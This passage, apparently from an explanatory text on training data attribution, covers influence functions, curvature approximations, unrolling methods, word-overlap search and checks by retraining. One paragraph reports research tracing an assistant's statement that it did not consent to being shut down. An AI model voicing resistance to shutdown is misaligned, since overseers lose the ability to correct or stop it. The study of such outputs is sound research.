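An influence estimate can lead an auditor to the right records even if its size is wrong. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They then deleted 20 of the 21 who hadn't and retrained the model, which misclassified many children in the test data. The coefficients didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked children. But when they traced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

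### Neural networks and damping

Neural networks break the assumptions about the minimum and the Hessian. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Many different parameter settings can also fit the data equally well, and the Hessian then has no inverse. The usual remedy replaces $H$ with $G+\lambda I$. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ approximates $H$ and never has negative curvature, and the damping term $\lambda I$ adds a little curvature in every direction. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse multiplies a gradient by 1,000 without damping and by about 10 with $\lambda=0.1$.

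Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the damped formula describes a slightly different effect, that of starting from the finished model and giving one example more weight while penalising any change in the model's other outputs and in its parameters. They therefore expect the formula to miss cases where an example helped to reorganise the network earlier in training.

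### Approximating the curvature

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, which is $10^{12}$ for a small network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing $H^{-1}\nabla q$ once for each query with an iterative procedure, then multiplying the result by the gradient of each training example. But the procedure can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

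Gradient similarity ignores the Hessian and scores each example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. This can rank examples in the wrong order. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second because most past loans provide information about the first. Loan A has a gradient of 3 along the first parameter only, loan B has a gradient of 1 along the second only, and the query has a gradient of 1 along each. Gradient similarity gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.3 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the gradients instead, which gives the two loans equal scores.

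Koh and Liang saw a similar error in a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. When they left the Hessian out of the influence calculation, every training image of a seven seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a seven, but when they included it, many of those training images turned out to make the model worse at recognising the test image.

Storage is another obstacle. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model for a million examples would take about 14,000 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Most tools compress them by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another attribution library, typically projects each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096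 outputs, this reduces 16.8 million entries to 4,096.

TrackStar rescales each gradient using statistics from Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the parameters in training, and projects it to a smaller size. It then roughly corrects for curvature using a matrix estimated from the gradients, and scales the results to equal length before comparing them. An auditor can store the compressed training gradients and reuse them for every new query. Because the results are scaled to equal length, the scores can rank examples but don't estimate how far the output would change.

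Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps more of the Hessian by exploiting the structure of a network's layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its own block of the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries. K-FAC treats the layers as independent of one another, and treats the inputs of each layer as independent of the gradients at its outputs. The block then factors into two matrices of 1,000 × 1,000, where $A$ describes how the inputs vary together and $S$ does the same for the output gradients:

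$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,\qquad G_{\text{layer}}^{-1}\,v\;\approx\;S^{-1}\,V A^{-1}$$

Here $V$ is the vector $v$ rearranged into the shape of the layer's weight matrix. The computer has to invert only the two small matrices, once per model.

The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the million directions that K-FAC finds for this layer but measures the curvature along each one directly. It stores about three million numbers, compared with two million for K-FAC. Damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured curvature before dividing.

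Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to trace outputs of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. No one had previously applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million. Computing gradients for the whole training corpus would still have taken as much computation as training the model, so they searched only part of it. They compressed the gradients of many queries and compared each training gradient with all of them at once.

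One query that Grosse and colleagues traced to training data was an assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the statement but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they must leave, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. They also found that a passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt.

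The assistant in this example had been fine-tuned, or trained further on selected data, but the researchers traced its statement through the pretrained model, so their results can't show whether the fine-tuning data caused it. The researchers also analyzed only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect of leaving out attention on a very small model. The time per comparison fell by about a quarter, but the time needed to fit the curvature barely changed, and accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.52.

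### Following the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it can't account for when an example appeared or how long training continued afterwards. Unrolling captures both by following the example's effect through each training step.

Suppose a lender fits the three-point regression by gradient descent, starting from a slope of 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and stops after two steps at a slope of 1.176. In the first step, the point (3,6) raises the slope by 0.6. The second step multiplies any earlier change by $1-0.1\times14/3=0.533$, so 0.32 of the 0.6 remains. The point adds another 0.37 in the second step, for a total of 0.69. The influence function at the final slope gives only 0.53.

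If the lender repeats both steps with the point's weight set to zero, the slope ends at 0.306, so the point's true effect is 0.87. Unrolling gives a closer estimate but also underestimates the effect because of the point's leverage. Without the point, the second step would have preserved 83% of an earlier change instead of 53%.

For a general model, let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$, which is 1 in the original run and 0 after deletion. With learning rate $\eta_k$ and batch size $B$ at step $k$,

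$$\frac{d\theta_T}{dw_i}=-\sum_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\,\nabla l_i(\theta_k),\qquad J_k=I-\eta_kH_k$$

where $\delta_k$ counts how often the example appears in batch $k$, and the matrices $J$ carry its effect through the later steps. TracIn, the checkpoint method from the first section, adds up the immediate effects of an example but leaves out these matrices.

Plain unrolling has to keep the parameters from every step. Bae and colleagues developed a cheaper approximation, SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant on average within each. In a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, SOURCE multiplies the example's gradient in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by

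$$F(\sigma)=\frac{1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

After 100 training steps at a learning rate of 0.1, $F$ is almost exactly 1 where the curvature is 1, the same as the factor $1/\sigma$ in the influence function. Where the curvature is 0.01, $F$ is 9.5 but $1/\sigma$ is 100, because training stopped long before the parameters could move that far. In the flattest directions, $F$ approaches $\bar\eta K$, which doesn't depend on the curvature, so SOURCE behaves like gradient similarity there. Damping with $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$ has nearly the same effect, which gives auditors a basis for choosing $\lambda$.

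The segments also make SOURCE suitable for models trained in several stages. Suppose a lender takes a language model pretrained on general text and fine-tunes it on its own letters. An influence function that pools both datasets assumes that the final parameters are the best fit to all the data, but fine-tuning may have made the model worse on the general text. SOURCE calculates an example's effect at the end of pretraining, then multiplies it by $e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}$ to account for fine-tuning. With the same learning rate and number of steps, 90% of the effect survives in a direction where the fine-tuning data have a curvature of 0.01, but less than 0.01% survives where the curvature is 1.

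SOURCE needs saved copies of the model from each segment of training, but not a record of the exact step at which each example was used. It takes as much computation as running an EK-FAC influence function once for each copy, and Bae and colleagues used six copies in their experiments.

MAGIC calculates the unrolled derivative without SOURCE's averaging. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the whole training run as one long function that turns the weights of the training examples into the query, and differentiate that function. The program works backwards from the last step to the first. To save memory it keeps only some of the intermediate models. When it needs another one, it starts from the most recent saved copy and repeats the training steps from there, as *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning, describes. The result is a derivative for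 every training example, from which the auditor can estimate the effect of deleting any group:

$$q(w)\approx q(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial q}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1)$$

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but its prediction is still a linear estimate. On the three-point regression, trained to its minimum, it would also predict a fall of 0.230, when the actual fall is 0.643.

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so MAGIC explains one particular model rather than the average result of the training procedure. This suits an audit, but the auditor must be able to repeat the run exactly. Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect of that change. Many standard training routines aren't smooth. Developers can often modify them to be, but they must do so before training the model.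 If the original run wasn't smooth, applying MAGIC may mean explaining a slightly different model from the one in use.

### Similar examples and shared words

Auditors can also look for training examples that resemble the query. One common method runs the query and each training example through the model and compares their internal representations, usually the activations of the last hidden layer. This requires no gradients, but the most similar examples aren't necessarily the most influential. In the three-point regression, deleting (1,1), the training point most similar to a new case at $x=1$, changes the prediction by only 0.049, while deleting the most distant point, (3,6), changes it by 0.643. Bae and colleagues add that similarity scores can't identify examples that push the model away from its answer.

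Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish in photographs. For a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, a training image's influence on a prediction closely followed its distance in raw pixels from the image being classified. For a neural network the link was much weaker, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs.

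Word overlap doesn't even require the model. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the version that Grosse and colleagues used, a document's score is the sum, over the tokens it shares with the query, of

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{C-c+0.5}{c+0.5}+1\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of documents and $c$ the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a million documents, a token that occurs in ten of them adds 11.5, and one that occurs in half of them adds 0.7.

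Grosse and colleagues sometimes used this score to choose 10,000 candidate passages, then computed influence only for those. This saves much computation, but they warn that it biases the result. A filter based on shared words would tend to discard passages like the one about the man in the desert.

BM25 can still do very well when the model has learned a fact from a particular passage. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts. For each generated passage, they trained the model for one more step on the training examples that a method ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of the passage changed. On Wikipedia, BM25's top-ranked example changed it by 159% on average, compared with 4% for TrackStar's. On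 the literary texts, where style mattered more than facts, the top 20 examples from a text-embedding search changed it by 259%, compared with 104% for BM25's top 20.

These figures probably overstate BM25's performance, because an extra training step on a passage that shares words with the prediction will almost certainly affect the probability of those words. The test also measures the effect of seeing an example again, not of never having seen it. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar's curvature correction that adapts to the query.

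Their own method reverses the direction of the trace. It trains one copy of the model to make the generated passage more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training examples by the absolute difference in their loss between the two copies. This can work partly because the product $\nabla q^\top H^{-1}\nabla l_i$ in the influence formula has the same value whether the example moves the parameters and the auditor measures the query, or the reverse. The method needs only each training example's loss under the two copies, not its gradient. Because the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, it doesn't show whether an example made the passage more or less likely.

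### Current costs

Liu and colleagues timed several methods on one B200 GPU with 183 GB of memory. They continued training three language models on 512 short sequences for 16 steps, then traced 64 queries. The times below exclude training. The projected version of EK-FAC compresses each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers.

| Method and library | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
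|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, projected (dattri-LLM) | 15 s | 50 s | 126 s |
| EK-FAC, full (dattri-LLM) | 17 s | 447 s | 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, full (Bergson) | 171 s | 4,560 s | Out of memory |
| TrackStar (Bergson) | 34 s | 289 s | 368 s |
| SOURCE (Bergson) | 846 s | 28,026 s | Out of disk space |
| MAGIC (Bergson) | 1,265 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |

Running times are easiest to compare within one library, since the same method, full EK-FAC, took ten times as long in Bergson as in dattri-LLM. In Bergson on GPT-2, MAGIC took about 37 times as long as TrackStar. MAGIC's running time grows with the length of the training run and the number of queries, because it goes back through training for each query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes an extension that handles many queries together.

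The dattri-LLM library also includes a method called AdamW-influence, which unrolls the steps of the widely used AdamW optimiser. Using all parameters, it took 1,137 seconds on GPT-2, and its estimates matched the results of retraining about as well as MAGIC's did. A faster version uses only 8,192 randomly sampled parameters from each layer. It took 28 seconds on GPT-2 and 170 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter model, but was somewhat less accurate.

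These memory limits apply to training all of a model's parameters. Quirke and colleagues ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model by training only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, on 130 million tokens. For a run of $N$ steps, the original MAGIC procedure needs disk space proportional to $\log N$ and computation proportional to $N\log N$. Bergson also offers an alternative that needs less computation, proportional to $N$, but more disk space, proportional to $\sqrt N$.

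For very large models, influence functions and gradient similarity remain the practical choice. On four H200 GPUs, dattri-LLM's projected EK-FAC processed 337 sequences of 512 tokens per second for a half-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second for a 110-billion-parameter model. At the slower rate, scoring a billion training tokens would take about four days, and a trillion would take about 11 years. A long run would probably be somewhat faster, because the test covered only 512 sequences and included the fixed time needed to fit the curvature.

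| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words, weighted by rarity | Training text | Very low; no model | To find a copied fact or phrase |
| Similarity of representations | Whether the model processes two inputs alike | Final parameters; training data | One run of the model per example | To find related examples quickly |
| Gradient similarity | The immediate effect of one more training step on the example | Final parameters; training data | One gradient per example | For a first search with a very large model |
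| TrackStar | A ranking by influence, with a rough correction for curvature | Final parameters; training data; optimiser statistics | One gradient per example, stored in compressed form | For many queries on a large dataset |
| EK-FAC influence function | The effect of a small change in an example's weight, near the final model | Final parameters; training data | One gradient per example, plus fitting the curvature | When only the final model is available |
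| SOURCE | The average effect of deleting an example at a given stage | Copies of the model from each stage; learning rates; training data | EK-FAC times the number of copies | For training in several stages |
| MAGIC | The exact derivative for one particular run | The ability to repeat the run exactly | One pass back through training per query | For a few important queries about fine-tuning |

Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows, because methods closer to it were more accurate in their tests. But the developer's records often determine which methods can be used. Models such as Llama and Qwen are available only in their final form, so outside auditors can apply SOURCE or MAGIC only to fine-tuning they do themselves. A developer who expects an audit can prepare by saving intermediate copies of the model. The developer can also use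 the dattri-LLM library to record gradients during training without changing the existing training program.

A lender with a simple statistical model doesn't need these approximations. In a logistic regression with 50 parameters, the Hessian has 2,500 entries, and a computer can invert it almost instantly. The lender can compute the influence of each of its million past loans on a rejected applicant's score, correct the estimates for leverage, and then retrain the model without the few most influential loans.

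## Checking whether an attribution to training data is correct

A tracing method produces a ranked list even when no training example had much effect, so an auditor has to check the list before acting on it. Strictly, an attribution is correct if its scores predict how the model's behaviour on the query would change after retraining on different data. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, auditors often first check whether the top examples are related to the behaviour at all. The checks, in order of increasing compute and strength of evidence, are to compare the list with random examples and a word search, compare several tracing methods, repeat the trace on models trained with different random seeds, and retrain on random subsets of the data.

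### Comparing the list with chance and with a word search

Suppose a lender wants to know why its chatbot promises customers a refund, and seven of the ten highest-scoring training letters mention refunds. That result is informative if only 2% of all the letters mention refunds, but not if 70% do, because ten letters chosen at random would then include about seven. The lender should also run BM25, the word-overlap score from the previous section. If BM25 returns the same letters, the attribution method has added little for its extra computation, although those letters may still be the ones that led the chatbot to promise refunds.

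Lists like this are hard to judge by eye, because a reader can find some connection between almost any two texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore created cases with a known answer. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one language model on the full corpus and a second on what remained. They kept only the test sentences for which the first model preferred the correct version to every incorrect one and the second model didn't. The first model had evidently needed the removed sentences to get these cases right, so a good tracing method should rank those sentences highly.

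The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. Removing training sentences in which words such as "anymore" follow a negation lowered the largest model's accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. For three of the four patterns, accuracy in the larger models fell to about chance or below.

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two names, such as Paris and France, appeared together in at least ten sentences. They removed those sentences, along with sentences containing only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. The model trained on their main corpus knew about 113 of 601 such facts, but only 52 passed the check. More than half of the known facts could therefore still be learned without their direct evidence. A separate model trained on Wikipedia supplied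 another 261 facts that passed.

The researchers then ran gradient similarity, TrackStar and a compressed form of K-FAC on a sample of about five million sentences. They ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern or fact, for the best method in each case.

| Pattern or fact | Correct and incorrect version | Best tracing method | BM25 |
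|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 51% at most | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 51% at most | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
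| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 26% | Lower |

Ten randomly chosen sentences would almost never include one that contains both names from a given fact, so even 26% is far better than chance. K-FAC did best on all four patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity did worst on all of them.

BM25's perfect score on reflexive pronouns is less impressive than it looks. The two versions differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting their scores turns BM25 into a search for one word, and that word nearly always appears with the pattern. The same subtraction makes BM25 worse on facts, because only "France" is left and BM25 retrieves sentences about France that don't mention Paris.

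An auditor may not have an incorrect version of the sentence to subtract. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, question order and "there", but it wasn't enough for reflexives or for words that need a negation. An auditor tracing a chatbot's answer should therefore try to write a nearly identical answer without the suspect behaviour and trace the difference between the two. These results come from small models, each trained with a single seed, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

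### Whether indirectly relevant examples are errors

Many of the top sentences that lacked the full pattern still contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself" because both connect a masculine pronoun to the boy. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both.

Whether these are errors depends on the auditor's question. A sentence that only mentions Paris is a wrong answer for a publisher who wants to know which documents state a fact. It may be a right answer when the question is which data would change the model's output, since a model can become more likely to give an answer simply because the name appeared often in its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by William Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns that supports this reading. Removing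 the most influential sentences that lacked a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing the same number of random sentences.

The 35% score for facts also understates how much of the removed data the methods recovered. A sentence counted as a hit only if it contained both names, but the researchers had also removed some sentences that contained just one.

Some retrieved sentences are harder to justify as attributions. Of the top sentences retrieved for facts, 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. An auditor can check for this by comparing the length of the top examples with the corpus average.

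### What to do when methods disagree

An auditor who runs two tracing methods will often get different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

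A small logistic regression, trained separately for each query, used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text embeddings. Rank correlations over all the documents were even lower, and they were negligible between gradient and embedding methods.

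Plain gradient methods and a version corrected with the Hessian had almost no rank correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low correlation doesn't rule out using one method in place of another. But a method that ranked documents in exactly the reverse order would also pass their test, because the regression's only input is the difference between two scores, and it can give that difference a negative weight. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in roughly opposite order on others. If so, an auditor could substitute one for the other only after finding out which kind of query they had.

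Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that four of the methods ranked as most similar. BM25 often matched repeated instructions and templates. The other methods more often matched the form of the answer, and sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff.

When methods disagree, the auditor should first rule out trivial causes, such as opposite sign conventions or different queries. A majority vote is a poor way to settle any remaining disagreement, because three gradient methods that agree may share an error. Agreement between families is stronger evidence, though not proof. It is better to combine the top examples from each family into one list of candidates and test those by retraining. If retraining isn't possible, the auditor should report every list. Choosing the main method before seeing any results also helps, because, as Schoenegger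 and Roth warn, someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

Filtering millions of documents with a method that needs little compute, before applying one that needs much more, saves computation. If that is the only aim, they recommend choosing both methods from the same family, which rules out using BM25 to filter documents for an influence function.

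### The same data can produce different models

Retraining a neural network on the same data usually gives a slightly different model, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. The leave-one-out effect therefore varies from run to run, so a single retraining can't measure it reliably.

Suppose an applicant's predicted risk varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and removing one old loan lowers it by 0.01 points on average. To detect a difference that small, the lender would need about 80,000 runs with the loan and another 80,000 without it. If the lender instead removed a large group of loans that together changed the predicted risk by 1 point, about eight runs of each kind would be enough.

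Earlier studies had found that influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that much of this apparent failure is noise in the retraining results. They treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. The simplest version is the mean influence, the difference between the average outputs with and without the example:

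$$\text{mean influence}_i=\mathbb{E}\big[q(\theta_D)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q(\theta_{D\setminus i})\big]$$

Here $\theta_D$ is a model trained on the whole dataset $D$, and the expectation is over training runs. With this approach, common attribution methods approximated the distribution of leave-one-out results well in the experiments.

A training example can also change how much the outputs vary across retraining runs. In a small regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. For a lender, a score based on averages would miss a record of the second kind if it left an applicant's average risk near 8% but determined whether individual runs put that risk between 7% and 9% or between 3% and 13%.

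In practice, an auditor can train a few copies of the model with different seeds, trace the same query in each, and see which examples rank near the top in all of them. An example that ranks highly in only one copy may have affected that copy, but it doesn't show how the data usually affect a model. An auditor who needs to explain one specific deployed model can use MAGIC instead.

### Influence functions without a single minimum

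The influence formula in the previous section assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss. Traditional derivations also assume a convex loss, which has one lowest point. The loss of a neural network has many minima, and training with different seeds can lead to different ones, so critics doubted that the formula was meaningful for such models.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if the learning rate shrinks gradually and a run settles into a local minimum, the effect that unrolling calculates for an example converges to the influence formula evaluated at that minimum, plus a part in directions where the loss is flat. Their result doesn't require a convex loss. The formula therefore describes how each trained model would shift near its own minimum. An auditor can approximate the distribution of models trained without an example by taking several models trained with it and applying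 the formula's shift to each one.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that its curvature at the minimum is either zero or clearly above zero, that the example does not push the parameters in a flat direction, and that training approaches the minimum fast enough. On a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolling and the influence formula rose to about 0.9 late in training. The flat directions had almost no effect on the predictions.

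This answers the objection about convexity, but some doubts about neural networks remain. The theorem describes the limit of long training, which developers of large models rarely reach. The formula also describes only small shifts within each model's valley, so it doesn't cover cases where removing data sends some training runs into a different valley.

### Retraining on random subsets

The strongest general check is to compare attribution scores with the results of real retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that the usual substitute for removing one example at a time is to retrain the model on many random subsets and check whether the scores predict the results. Each retraining tests the scores of many examples together.

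The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The auditor draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, often half the data each, and retrains the model on every subset with several seeds. Let $F_q(S_m)$ be the average value of query $q$ over those seeds. The attribution method's prediction $G_q(S_m)$ is the sum of its scores for the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over $Q$ queries:

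$$\mathrm{LDS}=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\operatorname{corr}_m\big(\operatorname{rank}G_q(S_m),\ \operatorname{rank}F_q(S_m)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the method puts all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order is no better than chance. The three-point regression from the previous section is small enough to calculate by hand. The query is the prediction for a new case at $x=1$, which equals the slope. The influence formula gave the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) influence scores of −0.046, −0.184 and 0.230. For comparison, a simple similarity method scores the point nearest the new case 3, the next 2 and the farthest 1.

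| Training subset | Sum of influence scores | Sum of similarity scores | Slope after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) and (2,2) | −0.230 (3rd) | 5 (1st) | 1.00 (3rd) |
| (1,1) and (3,6) | 0.184 (1st) | 4 (2nd) | 1.90 (1st) |
| (2,2) and (3,6) | 0.046 (2nd) | 3 (3rd) | 1.69 (2nd) |

The influence scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, so their LDS is 1. For the similarity scores, the differences in rank are 2, 1 and 1, and the standard formula gives

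$$1-\frac{6\,(2^2+1^2+1^2)}{3\,(3^2-1)}=-0.5$$

A real check needs many more than three subsets. The LDS also measures only the order of the effects and ignores their size, so the influence scores in this example get a perfect LDS even though they put the effect of removing (3,6) at 0.230 instead of 0.643.

If a random subset contains $k$ of the second lender's four duplicate records from the first section, the retrained model predicts $k/(k+1)$, while the influence scores predict a value that rises by 0.04 for each record. Both increase with $k$, so the LDS is again 1. But as the previous section showed, the scores greatly understate the effect of removing all four records. An auditor who plans to delete a whole group of records can't rely on a good LDS to predict how much the model will change.

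*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds that the LDS tests only sums of individual scores, so it can't evaluate a method's account of how examples interact. Suppose four training examples form two pairs, and a model learns a rule only if it has at least one example from each pair. The model then learns the rule from four of the six possible two-example subsets. All four examples are equally important, so they should get equal scores, but the sums then predict the same result for all six subsets.

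Seed noise lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the true averages across subsets. If the auditor averages $R$ runs per subset, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks to

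$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

and in their tests the rank correlation behaved almost the same way. They trained thousands of models to estimate $\lambda$, and found a median of 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With five runs per subset, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 on the image classifier, compared with 0.96 on GPT-2. Scores from different models therefore aren't directly comparable.

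EK-FAC scored 0.464 on GPT-2 when Vary and colleagues averaged its attributions over ten models. Correcting for seed noise would raise the score only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall must have other causes, such as the method's own approximations. This score is high enough for the method to be useful for finding candidates, but too low to justify acting on a single example.

Vary and colleagues also show how to do this check with fewer retrainings. The auditor trains two models per subset, estimates the noise from the difference between them, and subtracts it from the variance of the two-run averages. Suppose the variance is 1.0 for those averages and 0.8 for runs on the same subset. Averaging two runs leaves 0.4 of noise, so the true variance is 0.6, and an observed correlation of 0.50 becomes $0.50/\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.65$. In their experiments, two runs per subset reproduced the usual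 five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. A separate correction for the number of subsets made 32 subsets as informative as 96 on the image classifier. But 32 subsets with two runs each still require 64 retrainings, which is practical for a small model or a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a large language model.

### Errors in methods that follow the training run

A low score doesn't show which approximation caused the error. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate the sources of error for methods that unroll the training run. They remove one example from one training step, keep everything else the same, and let the run finish. The seed stays fixed, so seed noise doesn't affect the comparison.

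The first source of error is a mismatch between the formula and the real training procedure. Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. To account for this, Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence, which is included in the dattri-LLM library. The second source is the linear estimate, which becomes less accurate as a small change spreads through many later steps. The third is numerical noise, such as rounding, which was comparatively small.

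The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and real effects for some of their models, all of which they trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent assumed | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
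| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but they were still poor at high learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation for the small network was only 0.21 even with the corrected method. An auditor should therefore ask which optimiser and learning rates were used before choosing a method, and treat scores from runs with high learning rates as rough.

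The accuracy of influence scores also depends on when an example appears in training. On the handwritten digits, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, but less well for earlier batches, whose effects had to pass through more steps. A low score may therefore be weaker evidence that an example had little influence if the example appeared early. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the real error was between 0.83 and 0.89, but they tested it only on two small networks trained on digits.

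### When removing any one example changes almost nothing

Improving the approximation won't reveal an influential training example if none exists. Dai and Gifford (2026) report in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*) that such cases become more common as image generators learn from more data, an effect they call attribution decay. They measured how much each generated image changed when they removed each training example in turn, and recorded the largest change. If even the largest change is small, no single example can explain the image.

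Retraining a generator for every example would have been far too expensive, so they built one from which they could remove any example exactly. The generator is an ensemble of separately trained components, an approach they had already described in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). Each training example goes to a different combination of components, and every example goes to the same number of them. Four components are enough for six images, A to F:

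| Component | Training images |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

To remove image A, the researcher switches off components 1 and 2. The other two have never processed A, but together they have learned from all five other images. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of components, so 20 components would in principle be enough for 184,756 images.

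The components are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At every step, the ensemble averages its components' predictions. Dai and Gifford generated each image once with all the components, then again from the same noise without the components trained on a given example.

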